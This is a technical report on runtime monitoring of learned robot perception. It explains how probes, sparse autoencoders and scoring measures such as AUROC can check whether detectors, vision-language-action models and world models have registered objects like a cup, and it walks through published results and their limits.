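# Runtime monitoring of robot perception through internal scene representations

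## How learned robot perception works and what a monitor can read

Runtime monitoring of robot perception means checking, while a robot works, whether the neural networks that interpret its camera or lidar data have got the scene right. This is difficult because there are no labels marking where every cup in a kitchen stands, as there would be in a test set. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Performance Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, include this absence of labels in their definition of the task. They say the purpose of monitoring is to raise an alarm so that the robot can switch to a fail-safe mode or hand control to a less capable but safer system.

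A monitor can read a network's input, its output, or the numbers it computes in between. The survey traces the general idea back to a 2012 program that evaluated the output of a human-pose estimator. By 2019 Rahman and two co-workers were using a detector's internal features to find traffic signs that the detector had missed. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, now lists a network's internal "situation representation" as something to monitor in operation, along with its input and output. They consider the internal representation the least developed of the three.

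### One camera frame, three kinds of system

Suppose a robot has to lift a bowl off a table, and its camera shows a cup standing partly behind the bowl. Different kinds of network process the image differently, but the first steps are much the same in all of them.

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are its activations. Valentin and colleagues use a vision transformer, a common type of image network, that divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 16-by-16 grid of small squares, called patches, and computes 384 numbers for each. Every patch keeps its place in the grid up to the last layer, so the patches that cover the cup are an obvious place to look for information about it. Other patches can also hold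 information about the cup, because the layers mix information between patches.

**An object detector** outputs an explicit list of objects. Each entry has a box, a label such as "cup" and a confidence score. The system drops entries that score below a threshold set by the engineer. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) used a threshold of 0.695 for a detector that finds runways in landing images, in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. The list makes two kinds of error easy to define. A missed object is present but absent from the system's report, and a phantom object is one that the system reports, or represents internally, although it is not there.

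The detector can miss the cup in two ways. It may produce a box for the cup but score it 0.5, so the threshold removes it, or it may produce no candidate box at all. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) points out that in the second case a check on confidence scores has nothing to examine. A monitor can still read the activations, which in a detector usually take the form of feature maps. These are grids laid over the scene, with one grid, or channel, for each pattern the layer has learned to respond to. *TRIM* reads them at three depths of a lidar detector, with 128 channels at the first and 256 at each of the other two.

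**A vision-language-action model (VLA)** turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. *OpenVLA* (2024) presents an openly released one with about seven billion parameters, and the frame of the table would pass through it like this:

1. Two image encoders each turn the picture into 256 patch vectors, as *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes, and the model joins the two sets patch by patch.
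2. A small network converts each joined vector into a token, the unit of input that a language model works on. The words "lift the bowl" become tokens as well.
3. All the tokens go through the language model Llama 2, which has 32 layers and holds 4,096 numbers per token, by the account in *ROCKET* (2026).
4. Out come seven numbers that move the robot's hand. The model picks each one from 256 possible values.

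This sequence does not include a list of objects, and training did not require one, since the training error counts only the action tokens. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of such models on a real robot arm, describes spatial reasoning, language understanding and action prediction as learned implicitly in one shared representation space, so there is no separate perception module to inspect. If the arm starts along a path that will knock over the cup, the seven numbers do not show whether the network failed to register the cup or registered it and chose a bad path anyway. Any evidence of which happened is in the activations, which for the image tokens alone come to more than 33 million numbers per frame across the 32 layers.

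Newer VLAs have not changed this. In *CogACT2*, Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a 2.4-billion-parameter model whose action-generating part receives every image and text token, without a summarising step. They trained the model to predict boxes on part of its data and found that this helped it connect instructions to objects, but it does not predict boxes while controlling a robot. Even if it did, the boxes would not help with the cup, because they cover only the instruction's target, here the bowl.

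**A world model** predicts how a scene will develop. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes one that works on activations and never draws a picture of the future. An encoder turns each frame into a 16-by-16 grid with 1,408 numbers per cell, about 360,000 in all, which serves as the model's latent state: its internal description of the scene. A second network, the predictor, takes that grid, the position of the robot's hand and a proposed movement, and computes what the grid should look like a moment later. To make the robot lift the bowl, an operator supplies a goal image of the bowl in the air. The system then searches for the sequence of movements that gives the smallest value of

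distance = Σ | predicted grid − goal grid |

where the sum runs over every number in the grid. The robot makes the first movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, scaled this design up to eight billion parameters and trained it on data from 12 types of robot. Their smaller models often opened the gripper by accident after a grasp and dropped the object, while models with two billion parameters or more kept it closed.

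A monitor can read both a world model's grid for the present frame and its predicted grids for later frames. The cup might appear in the present grid but be missing from the predicted ones. Planning gives little protection against this, because the distance it uses is computed over the whole scene, and a cup that occupies six of the 256 cells changes that distance only slightly.

### Turning activations into a statement about the scene

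Somebody has to translate all these numbers into "there is a cup". The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one fact about the scene from the activations of a frozen model, meaning a trained network whose weights stay unchanged throughout. The simplest version, a linear probe, uses only a weighted sum. For one token of OpenVLA it would compute

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

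where the h values are the activations, and the weights w and the constant b come from training on frames in which the presence of a cup is already known. A high score counts as "cup present". The reason to hope that something so simple will work is a theory that Valentin and colleagues also rely on, according to which a transformer represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. A weighted sum measures how far a set of activations extends in one direction.

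A readout is any value a monitor computes from activations, and a probe is one kind. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a different kind in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*. They note that a rule such as "the gripper is holding the object" normally needs an extra classifier or detector, and that every new concept may need another. They instead run reference images of the relevant situation through an image encoder and measure the distance between the current frame's activations and those of the nearest reference. In one example, the references show an object that the gripper has not yet grasped, and the threshold is 0.409. Over four successive frames, the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. It exceeds the threshold only in the last frame, where the gripper has closed on the object.

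In this report, a robot's "belief" about the cup is what its internal state represents about the cup, as measured by a stated readout. The term does not imply that the robot is conscious or that its movements depend on that information. A separate test is needed to show whether the movements depend on it.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

People use "the perception monitor" for devices that answer quite different questions:

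- **Do the activations represent a named object?** Someone has to choose the object in advance. A cup probe is silent about knives.
- **Has the detector missed something?** This needs a detector, and the answer may be no more specific than the question. The monitor of Yatbaz and colleagues flags a frame that contains a miss without indicating where the missing object is.
- **Is the task about to fail?** Objects may not come into it at all. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, detects coming failures from inconsistencies in a robot's behaviour and from departures from normal progress on the task, without any recorded failures to learn from.
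- **Is the input unfamiliar?** Here the monitor compares the current input with the training data, and needs no notion of a correct output.

Suppose the robot at the table runs a detector that lists the bowl but leaves out the cup. A probe on the detector's activations gives a high score for "cup", so the activations represent the cup even though the detector missed it. The arm happens to approach from the other side and lifts the bowl without trouble, so the task is not about to fail. The training data contained thousands of similar tables, so the input is familiar. If someone then switches on a red lamp, the input becomes unfamiliar, but the detector may well find both objects.

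Real networks, too, can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested a classifier that labelled 93.7 percent of a set of small photographs correctly. When they brightened the photographs by a factor of 2, it was still right on 80.4 percent. A monitor that rejected all the brightened photographs as unfamiliar would discard about four correct answers for every error it caught. The same monitor would miss the classifier's errors on the original photographs, because nothing about those photographs is unusual. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches rather than by how well it spots unusual inputs.

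Checks for unfamiliar input can still be useful. Dario and colleagues ran three monitors on their runway detector, which made an error on 20.2 percent of 2,212 test images. One monitor checked whether the aircraft was inside its permitted approach path, another whether the image had unusual brightness, saturation or similar properties, and the third whether the detector's late activations fell outside the range seen in correct detections. Each caught errors on between 4.0 and 4.6 percent of the images. Together they caught errors on 9.7 percent of the images, nearly half of all the detector's errors, so they largely caught different errors. But they also rejected 39 percent of the images the detector had got right.

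Of the three monitors, the activation monitor rejected the fewest ordinary images that the detector had handled correctly, about 8 percent, but it did badly on corrupted images. Under the heaviest noise, the detector failed on 81.6 percent of images, and the activation monitor caught errors on only 4.7 percent. The image-property monitor rejected every image, so it caught every error.

### How to score a monitor

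Take 100 frames. In 10 of them the detector has missed an object; call these the bad frames, and the other 90 good. The monitor gives each frame a score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. An invented monitor might behave like this:

| Threshold | Alarms on the 10 bad frames | Alarms on the 90 good frames | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 3 | 50% | 3% | 63% |
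| Middle | 8 | 18 | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Low | 10 | 45 | 100% | 50% | 18% |

Recall is the share of bad frames that set off an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of good frames that do. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. At the middle threshold, 8 of the 26 alarms are correct.

All three measures change with the threshold, so researchers like to compare monitors by AUROC, which does not. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad frame scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Here there are 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. If the bad frame has the higher score in 798 of them, the AUROC is 798/900, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

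A monitor can have a good AUROC and still raise too many false alarms to be practical, because AUROC doesn't account for how rare the bad frames are. If misses occur in one frame out of 100, the middle threshold, with its 80 percent recall and 20 percent false-alarm rate, gives 8 correct alarms and 198 false ones in 1,000 frames. Precision falls to 4 percent, while the AUROC stays the same. False alarms also come more often when the model runs faster. OpenVLA runs at about six steps per second on a single high-end graphics card, so a 20 percent false-alarm rate would mean more than one false alarm every second.

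The same arithmetic applies to published results. The best version of the monitor from Yatbaz and colleagues reaches an AUROC of 0.704 on 6,019 driving frames, 918 of which contain a miss. When set to catch 95 percent of the frames with a miss, it also raises an alarm on 75.9 percent of the frames without one. Its precision at that setting is roughly 18 percent, and 15 percent of all frames contain a miss, so an alarm gives very little information about whether a frame contains one.

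Whether a frame is labelled good or bad also depends on what a paper counts as a miss. Yatbaz and colleagues consider only road users in a strip 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car, and accept any box of the right class whose centre is within 3 metres of the object's. A stricter rule would label some of the good frames bad, even with the same detector.

Finally, a monitor's AUROC needs a baseline for comparison. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tried to predict when a network that draws lane maps would be off by more than half a metre on average. The best measure of how unusual the activations were reached an AUROC of 0.729, and a trained probe on the activations reached 0.780. A monitor that used only the finished lane map reached 0.825, and adding the activations to it brought no measurable gain. Their second system,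 a driving planner that goes from camera images to a planned path, is closer to a VLA. For that system, a monitor using the activations reached 0.868, while one using the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924.

Anyone building a monitor to predict failures should therefore first test how well the outputs alone predict them. It is harder to tell from the outputs whether the robot's network has registered the cup, at least for a VLA, whose output is seven numbers describing the hand's movement.

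## Building a readout of which objects are present

Training a linear probe to detect the cup from a VLA's activations is easier than choosing the frames and labels. Most mistakes happen in that choice, before training, and they tend to make the probe look better than it is.

### From robot runs to labelled frames

1. Write down the claim that the probe should read. "There is a cup" is too loose, because it could mean a cup anywhere in the room, a cup in the camera image or one particular blue cup. A usable version would be "at least a quarter of some cup is visible in the main camera's image".

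2. Run the robot with the model frozen, and record the activations. Some scenes must lack a cup but otherwise look the same, and the cup has to stand in different places. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, point out that an object and its location in the training data vary together, so an apparent "cup" signal may really be a signal for one corner of the table. The instruction can mislead a probe in the same way. If the words "lift the cup" come with every scene that has a cup in it, the probe can take its answer from the words. That information is easy to find: Grant and colleagues could tell from the late layers of several VLAs which category of instruction the model had received, with over 99 percent accuracy. So some runs should name a cup that isn't there, and others should contain a cup that the instruction doesn't mention.

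3. Label every frame. In simulation, a short program can compute the label from the simulator's record of where everything is. On a real robot, someone has to annotate the images. The simulator also lists cups that the camera can't see, so the program must apply the visibility rule from step 1. Each label must also describe the same moment as the activations. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe a loop that language models lack: the activations influence the robot's movement, the movement changes the scene, and the changed scene produces the next activations. A label that comes one step late may describe a table from which the arm has just knocked the cup.

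4. Choose a layer and a set of tokens. For the layer, people usually train one probe on each and keep the best. For the tokens, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, average all of a layer's tokens into a single vector, on the assumption that the average keeps most of the relevant information. That is a strong assumption for small objects. A cup that covers 6 of 256 patches supplies about 2 percent of the average over those patches. The alternative is to score every patch separately and keep the highest score, but this takes far more storage. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, put the cost of keeping every token at about 3.5 terabytes for one layer and 2,000 recorded episodes. An episode is one attempt at a task from start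 to finish.

5. Split the data by whole episode. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a random split would put near-copies of the training frames into the test set. In LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, an episode lasts about 160 timesteps on average by the count of Swann and colleagues. Fifty episodes would therefore give some 8,000 frames, but far fewer independent examples. The builder needs three groups of episodes: one for training, one for choosing the layer and one for the final test. If the same scene recurs in many episodes, whole scenes should go into one group or another as well.

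### Training the probe

A sigmoid function turns the linear probe's score into a probability p:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here w·h is short for the weighted sum of the activations, and the sigmoid squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. Imagine a layer with only three activations, h = (1.2, −0.4, 0.7), and a probe with weights w = (1.5, −1.0, 0.5) and b = −1.2. Then

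w·h = 1.8 + 0.4 + 0.35 = 2.55

w·h + b = 2.55 − 1.2 = 1.35

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.35)) ≈ 0.79

The probe outputs a probability of p = 0.79 that a cup is present. This can be read as a 79 percent chance only if about 79 percent of the test frames with scores near 0.79 contain a cup. Choosing the value of p that should trigger an alarm is a separate decision.

Training adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty, which is −ln(p) for a frame with a cup and −ln(1 − p) for a frame without one. For the frame above, the penalty is 0.23 if there is a cup and 1.58 if there isn't. If there is no cup, the training program subtracts a small multiple of p, here 0.1p, from b, and subtracts 0.1p times each activation from the matching weight. The weights become (1.40, −0.97, 0.44) and b becomes −1.28. The same frame now gives p = 0.75, which is still too high but closer to the target of 0. The program repeats this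 process over all the training frames until the penalty stops falling.

The calculation is the same with 4,096 activations, only with more terms, and it takes little computing time while the robot runs. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted linear readouts to four VLAs, using recordings from simulation and from real robots. The readouts generally recovered states better than actions, though accuracy varied with the model, the dataset and the quantity being read. They also ran a readout live on one of the four, π0.5, with a controller that nudges the activations when the readout leaves a chosen range. Together, the readout and controller added about 1 percent to the model's computing time.

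### A constant answer can score 95 percent

Suppose 950 of 1,000 test frames contain a cup. A probe that ignores its input and always answers "cup" has an accuracy of 95 percent, but it gets all 50 frames without a cup wrong. A real probe that is right on 900 of the 950 frames with a cup and 45 of the 50 without one has a lower accuracy, 94.5 percent.

Two other measures avoid this. One is the average of the accuracy on frames with the object and the accuracy on frames without it. The constant answer scores 50 percent on this measure, and the real probe scores 92 percent. The other is AUROC, where the constant answer scores 0.5 because it never ranks one frame above another. Whichever measure the builder uses, they should report the constant answer's result alongside the probe's.

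*Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling* (2023) shows how much difference a baseline can make. Yun, Zeng and colleagues trained a small transformer to steer an agent through a grid world with randomly placed objects. A probe then predicted from the activations what type of object, if any, occupied each cell. The probe had two layers, so it was somewhat more powerful than a linear one. They compared it with a baseline that always gave the layout from the start of the episode, and with a probe on an untrained network with random weights. The table shows results for the model version that received the full layout at every step. The object columns use mean average precision, which gives each object type the same weight so that the many empty cells don't dominate.

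| Method | Object types, whole board | Object types, cells around the agent | Agent's location (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the starting layout | 82.2 | 39.8 | 7.4 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 27.4 | 47.7 | 10.2 |
| Probe on the trained network | 56.6 | 84.4 | 97.8 |

Across the whole board, the starting layout predicts where objects are much better than the probe does, because most objects never move. The probe is clearly better only for the agent's own location and the cells around it, where things change. A probe on the untrained network also scores 47.7 around the agent, so a probe can extract a fair amount from a network that has learned nothing.

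In the middle column, the probe recovered nearby objects much better than distant ones, even though the model received every object on the board at every step. Yun and colleagues read the activations at the action tokens, where the model computes its next move, so information about distant objects may have been available at other tokens. Similarly, a cup could be hard to read from a robot's model if it has no bearing on the next movement, so a low probe score at one token does not show that the whole network lacks information about the cup.

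### Reading relations between objects from OpenVLA

*Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed early attempt to read a scene from a VLA. They ran OpenVLA on ten LIBERO tasks, all of the form "pick up the black bowl" in some stated position "and place it on the plate", until they had five successful episodes of each task, 50 in all. At every timestep they recorded the activations from 33 layers, including the embedding layer.

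Detector programs marked 224 facts about objects as true or false in each frame. Each fact applies a property or a relation, such as "behind", "left of" or "inside", to particular objects, as in open(drawer) or on(bowl_1, plate_1). Another 12 facts concerned the robot's actions, such as whether it had grasped a bowl or should be moving towards the plate. Lu and colleagues trained two probes per layer, one for object facts and one for action facts, for a total of 66. Each probe used the sigmoid formula, with a separate row of weights for every fact. They split the data by whole episodes.

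Accuracy was above 0.90 in most layers for both kinds of fact, and only the embedding layer was much worse. Lu and colleagues had expected object facts to be easiest to read in early layers and action facts in later ones, but found no such pattern. They suspect their task was too easy. The objects stood in the same places in all ten tasks, apart from the two black bowls, and the robot always put a bowl on the plate.

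This makes the 0.90 hard to interpret. Before training, Lu and colleagues dropped every fact that was true in fewer than 1 percent or more than 99 percent of the training frames, including all facts about which objects stood on the table and whether the stove was on. But a fact that was true in 95 percent of frames stayed in, and always answering "true" would score 95 percent on it. They report no constant-answer baseline, so it is unknown how much better the probes did. The instructions also describe where the target bowl stands ("between the plate and the ramekin"), so a probe could have taken part of its answer from them. It would still have needed other information to follow the bowl once the robot had picked it up.

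A more basic problem for monitoring missing objects is that all ten tasks use the same objects, so the study covers only relations between objects that are always present. The 224 facts don't include "a bowl is present", and the filter would have removed it anyway because it would have been true in every frame. The probe for on(bowl_1, plate_1) has never received activations from a scene without a plate, so its output for such a scene is unknown. The training data also included no failed episodes, which are what a monitor is meant to detect.

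Lu and colleagues did go on to build a working monitor. They connected the probes to DIARC, a cognitive architecture, which is a program that keeps an explicit list of facts and reasons over them with rules. The combined system works as follows:

1. The user picks a command in DIARC, which passes it to OpenVLA.
2. At each timestep OpenVLA computes a movement, and the simulator carries it out.
3. Probes on two layers, the best one for object facts and the best one for action facts, turn the activations into a list of ones and zeros.
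4. DIARC adds the corresponding facts to its list of beliefs, and a screen shows them next to the camera picture, with newly true facts in green and newly false ones in red.

A program can check explicit facts for contradictions. If the probes indicate that the bowl is on the plate and inside the drawer at the same time, at least one of the two facts must be wrong, and DIARC can flag this without access to the true scene. This is useful during deployment, when the robot has no labels to check against.

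But a contradiction doesn't show which fact is wrong, or whether the error is in OpenVLA's activations or in the probe. With many probes, some errors will certainly come from the probes themselves. At 95 percent accuracy, an average frame has five errors among 100 facts. The check also misses errors that are consistent with each other. For example, if the activations contain nothing about the cup and every fact about it comes out false, this may not break any rule. Lu and colleagues demonstrated the system but did not measure how many errors the contradiction check catches.

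### A probe for whether an object exists

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models*, trained a probe on the question that Lu and colleagues left out. They studied LLaVA, which gives text answers to questions about images. LLaVA does not control a robot, but like OpenVLA it feeds image and text tokens into a language model. It sometimes describes objects that aren't in the picture, and Tan and colleagues wanted to know whether its activations already represent these objects.

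They had LLaVA describe every object in a set of photographs. For each token, they joined the activations from all layers into one long vector, and a linear probe turned this vector into a list of probabilities, one for each category of object. They applied the probe to two groups of tokens separately:

- **Image tokens** come first in LLaVA's input, and each token's activations depend only on what comes before it. The generated description therefore can't affect them. A high score for "bench" here must come from the image.
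- **Generated-text tokens** depend on the image and on everything LLaVA has written so far. A high score for "bench" here may be a consequence of earlier words.

Tan and colleagues present a single result, for a photograph of a skateboarder in mid-air with no bench in it. LLaVA's description mentioned two benches. The probe gave "bench" a high probability at some of the image tokens, and again around the point in the text where LLaVA wrote the word. They conclude that the error may have arisen while the model was processing the image, before it had written anything.

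They illustrate the probe with one photograph and give no accuracy for it over a larger set. Their choice of labels also limits what we can conclude from the probe. They gave every token from a photograph the same label for "bench", which was "yes" if LLaVA mentioned a bench in its description, whether or not the photograph contained one. So the probe learned to predict what LLaVA would mention. A skate park could raise the score for "bench" because LLaVA often mentions benches when it describes skate parks. Distinguishing this association from a representation of a bench requires further tests, including causal ones.

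Still, these labels suit the purpose better than true ones when LLaVA reports an object that isn't there. Training on true labels would have penalised the probe for answering "bench" on photographs like this one, and the probe might have learned to correct LLaVA's error instead of reading it. But true labels are better for objects that LLaVA misses. If LLaVA's activations represent a cup that its description leaves out, a probe trained on mentions learns to answer "no cup", which hides the discrepancy that a monitor should catch.

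A VLA's output doesn't mention objects, so the labels for training a probe have to come from the simulator or from people. The probe then learns to detect whatever in the activations correlates with a cup actually being present. If it gives a high score for a cup in an empty scene, the VLA may be representing a cup that isn't there, or the probe may be wrong.

### Sparse autoencoders: finding features without labels

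Sparse autoencoders promise a way around having to choose the objects in advance, as a probe requires. They are networks that split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and they train without labels. Swann and colleagues used a design that, leaving out a normalising step, comes to

z = ReLU(TopK(W₁x)) and x̂ = W₂z

where x is a vector of activations and z holds the features. TopK keeps the largest values, 100 out of 2,048 in their main setup, and sets the rest to zero. ReLU does the same to any negative values that remain. The second matrix, W₂, then rebuilds the activations as x̂, and training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. Because the network has to rebuild everything from 100 numbers, each feature should come to stand for some recurring pattern. A person then looks at the frames in which a feature is most active and gives it a name. If one of the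 features turns out to mean "cup", its value can serve as a readout.

Swann and colleagues trained such autoencoders on OpenVLA and on π0.5, which has a separate network, the action expert, for generating movements. They judged 95 of 120 randomly sampled features (79 percent) interpretable, but a feature could count as interpretable even if it was active only in one particular scene or episode. When they sorted all the features automatically, they classified between 89 and 99.6 percent as memorised in this sense, depending on the model and the dataset. For OpenVLA, only 42 of 9,389 features were general. The version of π0.5 trained on DROID, a large and varied collection of real-robot recordings, had the highest share of general features.

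Swann and colleagues trained the classifier behind those percentages on only 30 features, which they labelled by hand after leaving out ambiguous ones. They acknowledge that some features that look general are active so rarely that the classifier counts them as memorised. The same would happen to a feature for an object that appears in few episodes.

**Labels.** The autoencoder needs none for training, but attaching names takes work, and researchers have tried several ways to reduce it. Grant and colleagues trained over 520 autoencoders on five VLAs and named 79 concepts by comparing tasks that involve a concept with tasks that don't. This needs one label per task instead of one per frame. The score of a feature is

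score = d × frequency

where d is the standardised difference in the feature's activation between the two groups of tasks, and frequency is the share of samples in which the feature is among the most active. The second factor works against rare objects. A feature with d = 3 that is active in 5 percent of samples scores 0.15, while a vaguer one with d = 1 that is active in 40 percent scores 0.40. The comparison also fails when all the tasks share the same objects, as in the LIBERO tasks that Lu and colleagues used.

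Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the hand-labelling of features in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. Their program finds key moments in the path of the robot's hand, groups similar moments into events, and ranks features by how sharply their activation changes at those events. Because it finds these moments only from the hand's motion, it misses changes that don't affect that motion. Jin and colleagues give the examples of an object that slips and a switch from one object to another. The program would also miss a cup that appears next to the bowl without altering the arm's path.

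**Coverage of objects.** The features that researchers have described in VLAs so far mostly concern what the robot is doing. The eight general features that Swann and colleagues present in detail follow stages such as lining up the gripper, grasping, carrying and finishing. The closest to an object detector is active when the target object is visible between the gripper's open jaws, but it also responds when the gripper passes over other things. Another feature is most active when the robot grasps chess pieces in one particular office, and it responds more weakly to chess boards in other scenes. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) describes an autoencoder with 2,048 features, trained on 500 runs to find patterns of success and failure.

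Averaging may be one reason objects are scarce among the features. Swann and colleagues mostly averaged all tokens at each timestep, including up to 768 image tokens, so a small object would barely change the average. They also tried keeping the text tokens apart and averaging each camera's image tokens separately, but found the resulting features generally less interpretable.

The amount of data is another possible reason. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, decided against sparse autoencoders on the grounds that they need a lot of data, that their features vary with the dataset, and that open robot datasets are unlikely to cover everything a VLA has learned. They read single neurons instead. Each neuron in certain layers adds a fixed vector to the activations, and by checking which words in the model's vocabulary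 this vector makes more likely, they could often name the neuron, for example as "fast" or "up", with no further training. This method shows what a neuron contributes when it is active, but testing whether a "cup" neuron becomes active when a cup is in view takes labelled images.

An autoencoder can also lose information that the robot needs while rebuilding the activations almost perfectly. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the autoencoder of Jin and colleagues reproduced 99.9 percent of the variance in the activations, but when they ran the robot on the rebuilt activations, its success rate fell from 68 percent to zero. They attribute this to OpenVLA choosing movements from 256 fixed values, where a tiny error can change the choice and the errors add up. π0.5 kept a success rate above 95 percent in the same test. At the deeper OpenVLA layers they examined, only 3 to 8 percent of the 32,768 features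 were ever active. High reconstruction accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the features still represent a small object.

A probe's name comes from its labels, and the builder can measure how well the name fits. Buurmeijer and colleagues see this as the main difference between probes and autoencoders. They can compare their readouts with a known truth, whereas someone has to name an autoencoder feature by inspecting the episodes in which it is most active. That inspection can miss weaker activations, and it doesn't show how often a cup is present while the "cup" feature is inactive. Jin and colleagues had a vision-language model describe their events, but they say the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

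There is some evidence that the features are real. When Swann and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points, the strongest features in an example episode reappeared with similar patterns over time. But Grant and colleagues suggest that several features carry the same concept, because switching off single features linked to a concept had no effect on the task in 28 to 92 percent of the combinations they tried, depending on the model. If so, a monitor that watches one "cup" feature could report a missing cup when the information has only moved to another feature.

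Autoencoders have an advantage for research. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses them to compare VLAs with models that also compute an imagined future, and argues that probes provide no reusable set of features for such a comparison. This advantage matters less to someone monitoring a single robot. If the objects to watch for are known, a supervised probe is the better choice today. An autoencoder is more useful for discovering what else the activations contain. Anyone who finds a promising "cup" feature with an autoencoder still has to test it on labelled frames with and without cups, and those frames would be enough to train a probe.

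## Testing whether a readout shows what the robot uses

A cup probe can do well on held-out frames and still reveal little about what the robot will do. There are three claims someone might make for it, each stronger than the last, and each needs its own test:

- **The activations contain the information.** A probe can predict from them whether there is a cup. The test is accuracy on held-out episodes, compared with simple baselines.
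- **The readout follows the object.** The score rises when someone puts a cup on the table, and stays put when something else changes. The test uses pairs of scenes that differ only in the cup.
- **The robot acts on the information.** If someone changes the activations that represent the cup, the arm moves differently. The test is to make that change and watch the arm.

Not every monitor needs all three. If an alarm compares a cup probe with a detector's list of objects, the probe only has to track the cup, because the monitor uses the information even if the robot doesn't. But to conclude from a high score that the arm will steer around the cup, an engineer also needs evidence that the arm's movements depend on the information the probe reads.

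### Control tasks: could the probe have memorised the answers?

A probe with thousands of weights can memorise a lot. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much memorising helps the probe. They worked on language models, where a typical probe predicts a word's part of speech. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to output "verb" whenever it recognises the word "walk", with no information about the word's role in the sentence.

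A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. The researcher then trains the same kind of probe on the random labels and computes

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose one probe scores 95 percent on the real labels and 90 percent on the random ones, and another scores 93 and 60. The second probe is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity is 33 points instead of 5, so its result is much better evidence about the activations. Hewitt and Liang found that, for labelling parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy.

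A robot version needs something that recurs the way words do, such as the layout of the table. Each layout gets a random label, "cup" or "no cup". If the same layouts occur in the training and test data, as in the ten tasks of Lu and colleagues, a probe may do well on the random labels just by recognising the layout. If no layout occurs in both, the probe can only guess, and the control accuracy stays near 50 percent. Splitting the data by whole scenes therefore removes much of the problem.

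*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because the ideal model for such a task is a pure memoriser, so the task has little in common with a real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a network with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and activations that make every layout easy to recognise could lower the selectivity of a good cup probe. Low selectivity is a reason to collect more varied scenes, but it doesn't prove that the information is missing.

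### Paired scenes: does the score follow the cup?

Random labels can't reveal a shortcut that is correlated with cups, such as a corner of the table where cups usually stand. To test for such a shortcut, the builder can render each simulated frame twice, once with the cup and once without, keeping the arm, lighting and instruction the same. A second set of pairs removes a different object, such as a bowl.

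Suppose the probe's average output is 0.90 on the full scenes. If the average falls to 0.15 when the cup is removed but only to 0.85 when the bowl is removed, the probe is responding to the cup. If it falls to about 0.4 when either object is removed, the probe is probably responding to how crowded the table is.

Without a check like this, researchers can miss that a detector using a model's internal signals performs only slightly better than a rule that ignores them. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors that use the internal signals of vision-language models such as LLaVA to find phantom objects in image captions. The captions were written by six models for 5,000 photographs. The paper also tested a rule that uses neither the image nor the activations and treats an object as more suspicious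 the later its name appears in the caption. The rule reached an average AUROC of 0.797, and the best internal method reached 0.813.

| Detector | What it measures | Average AUROC | Share of score drop due to position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAR | Attention from the object's name to the image | 0.813 | 93% |
| PAS | Attention from the name to earlier words of the caption | 0.812 | 98% |
| Position alone | Place of the name in the caption | 0.797 | – |
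| GLSim | Similarity of the name's activations to the image patches and the end of the prompt | 0.795 | 67% |
| Internal Confidence | How well the image patches alone predict the name | 0.762 | none |
| Contextual Lens | Similarity of the name's activations to the image patches | 0.732 | 20% |

Attention is the weight a transformer gives to one token when it computes another. The position rule probably works because models tend to describe large, obvious objects first and small ones later, and the small ones are harder to recognise.

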